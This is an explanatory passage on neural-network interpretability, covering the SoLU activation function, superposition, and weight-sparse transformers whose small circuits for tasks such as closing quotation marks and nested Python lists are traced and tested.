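A softmax linear unit, or SoLU, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2022, makes neurons compete with each other:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

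The softmax turns a layer's values into positive fractions that add up to 1, with larger values getting larger fractions. Each neuron's activation is its input multiplied by its fraction. If one of four neurons receives an input of 3 and the others receive 0, its fraction is 0.87 and its activation is 2.6. If all four receive 3, each has a fraction of 0.25 and an activation of 0.75. A feature spread over four neurons is therefore weaker than one with its own neuron, which favors aligning features with neurons.

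This pressure does not remove the reason for superposition, since the network may still have more features than neurons. If a later step rescales the activations, small values can regain influence, and the network could store some features in them. Those features would not appear in a neuron's strongest activations, so the excerpts that activate it most could make it look more coherent than it is.

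Bills and colleagues also tried a sparse activation function, which Gabriel Goh suggested and Jeff Wu tested. OpenAI reported higher explanation scores with different activation functions, but not how much higher or how the change affected the model's predictions. If the changed models had also learned less, their neurons might have been easier to explain because they represented simpler things.

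### Transformers with few connections

A newer approach removes connections between neurons by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero during training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained models similar to GPT-2 this way on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025).

After each training step, the procedure keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the others to zero. It starts with a dense model, where nearly all the weights are nonzero, and gradually keeps fewer of them. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The researchers also limit activations so that about one in four is nonzero.

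A neuron with few connections can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the running total that passes between layers. This makes it harder to spread one concept over many neurons or coordinates, because each additional one takes up some of the limited connections.

To measure interpretability, the team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. In one, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, the team removed as much of the model as possible while keeping the error below a fixed level, then counted the remaining connections. At the same overall prediction error, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models.

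Comparing sparse and dense models with the same prediction error is a better test than comparing models of the same size, because the sparse model's simplicity can't then be the result of predicting code less well. The result suggests that dense models' circuits are tangled partly because of how the models are built, not only because the tasks require complicated concepts. But the tasks were simple, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether more abstract concepts would also become easy to understand.

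The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections and uses two MLP neurons. One fires on both kinds of opening quotation mark, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention step then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. On ordinary code, some but not all of the circuit's parts were exactly monosemantic, so a part can have other roles outside the task even when there are very few connections.

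Another circuit closes nested lists in Python, where a list inside another needs two closing brackets. The model detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the earlier tokens. A long list should dilute the average. For instance, two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 100 give only 0.02. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists correctly, and it often did. This supports their explanation more strongly than another example of the model successfully closing a list would.

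### The cost in capability and the effect of size

Sparse weights make the models less capable. With the total number of parameters fixed, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but raised the prediction error. Sparse models are also extremely inefficient to train and run. Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely to ever match the most capable models.

Increasing a model's total number of parameters by making it wider, while keeping the same number of nonzero weights, improved its predictions and made its circuits smaller. The wider model has more possible places for its connections, and each neuron has fewer connections. For example, if a model has a million nonzero weights spread across 10,000 neurons, each neuron has about 100 on average, compared with about 50 if the model has 20,000 neurons.

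This is the reverse of what OpenAI found in 2023, but "larger" means something different here. Widening a layer in an ordinary transformer gives each neuron more connections, whereas researchers can add neurons to the sparse models without adding connections. If neurons in large models are hard to explain partly because each has so many connections, the number of parameters could be the wrong measure of size. The experiment does not test this directly, because it measured circuit size, not how well descriptions predict neuron activations.

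The improvement with size may also have limits. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, fewer than GPT-2 Small has. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that large parts of even these small models remain unexplained and that the approach may not extend to more capable systems.

By July 2026, researchers were trying to explain the individual weights of such models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests a sparse model trained on code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and the dense Pythia 70M. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models passed its two interpretability checks, far more than in the dense models. Pythia 70M is the smallest model in its family, so dense weights can be hard to explain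 even in a small model.

To apply the method to existing models, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside a dense one, with small networks called bridges that can convert each model's activations into the other's before each attention or MLP step. They train the pair to match the dense model's predictions even when part of the computation runs in the sparse model. A person could then study the sparse version of a behaviour and check whether changes to it have the same effect in the dense model. The results are preliminary, but this approach avoids having to build a capable model from sparse weights alone.
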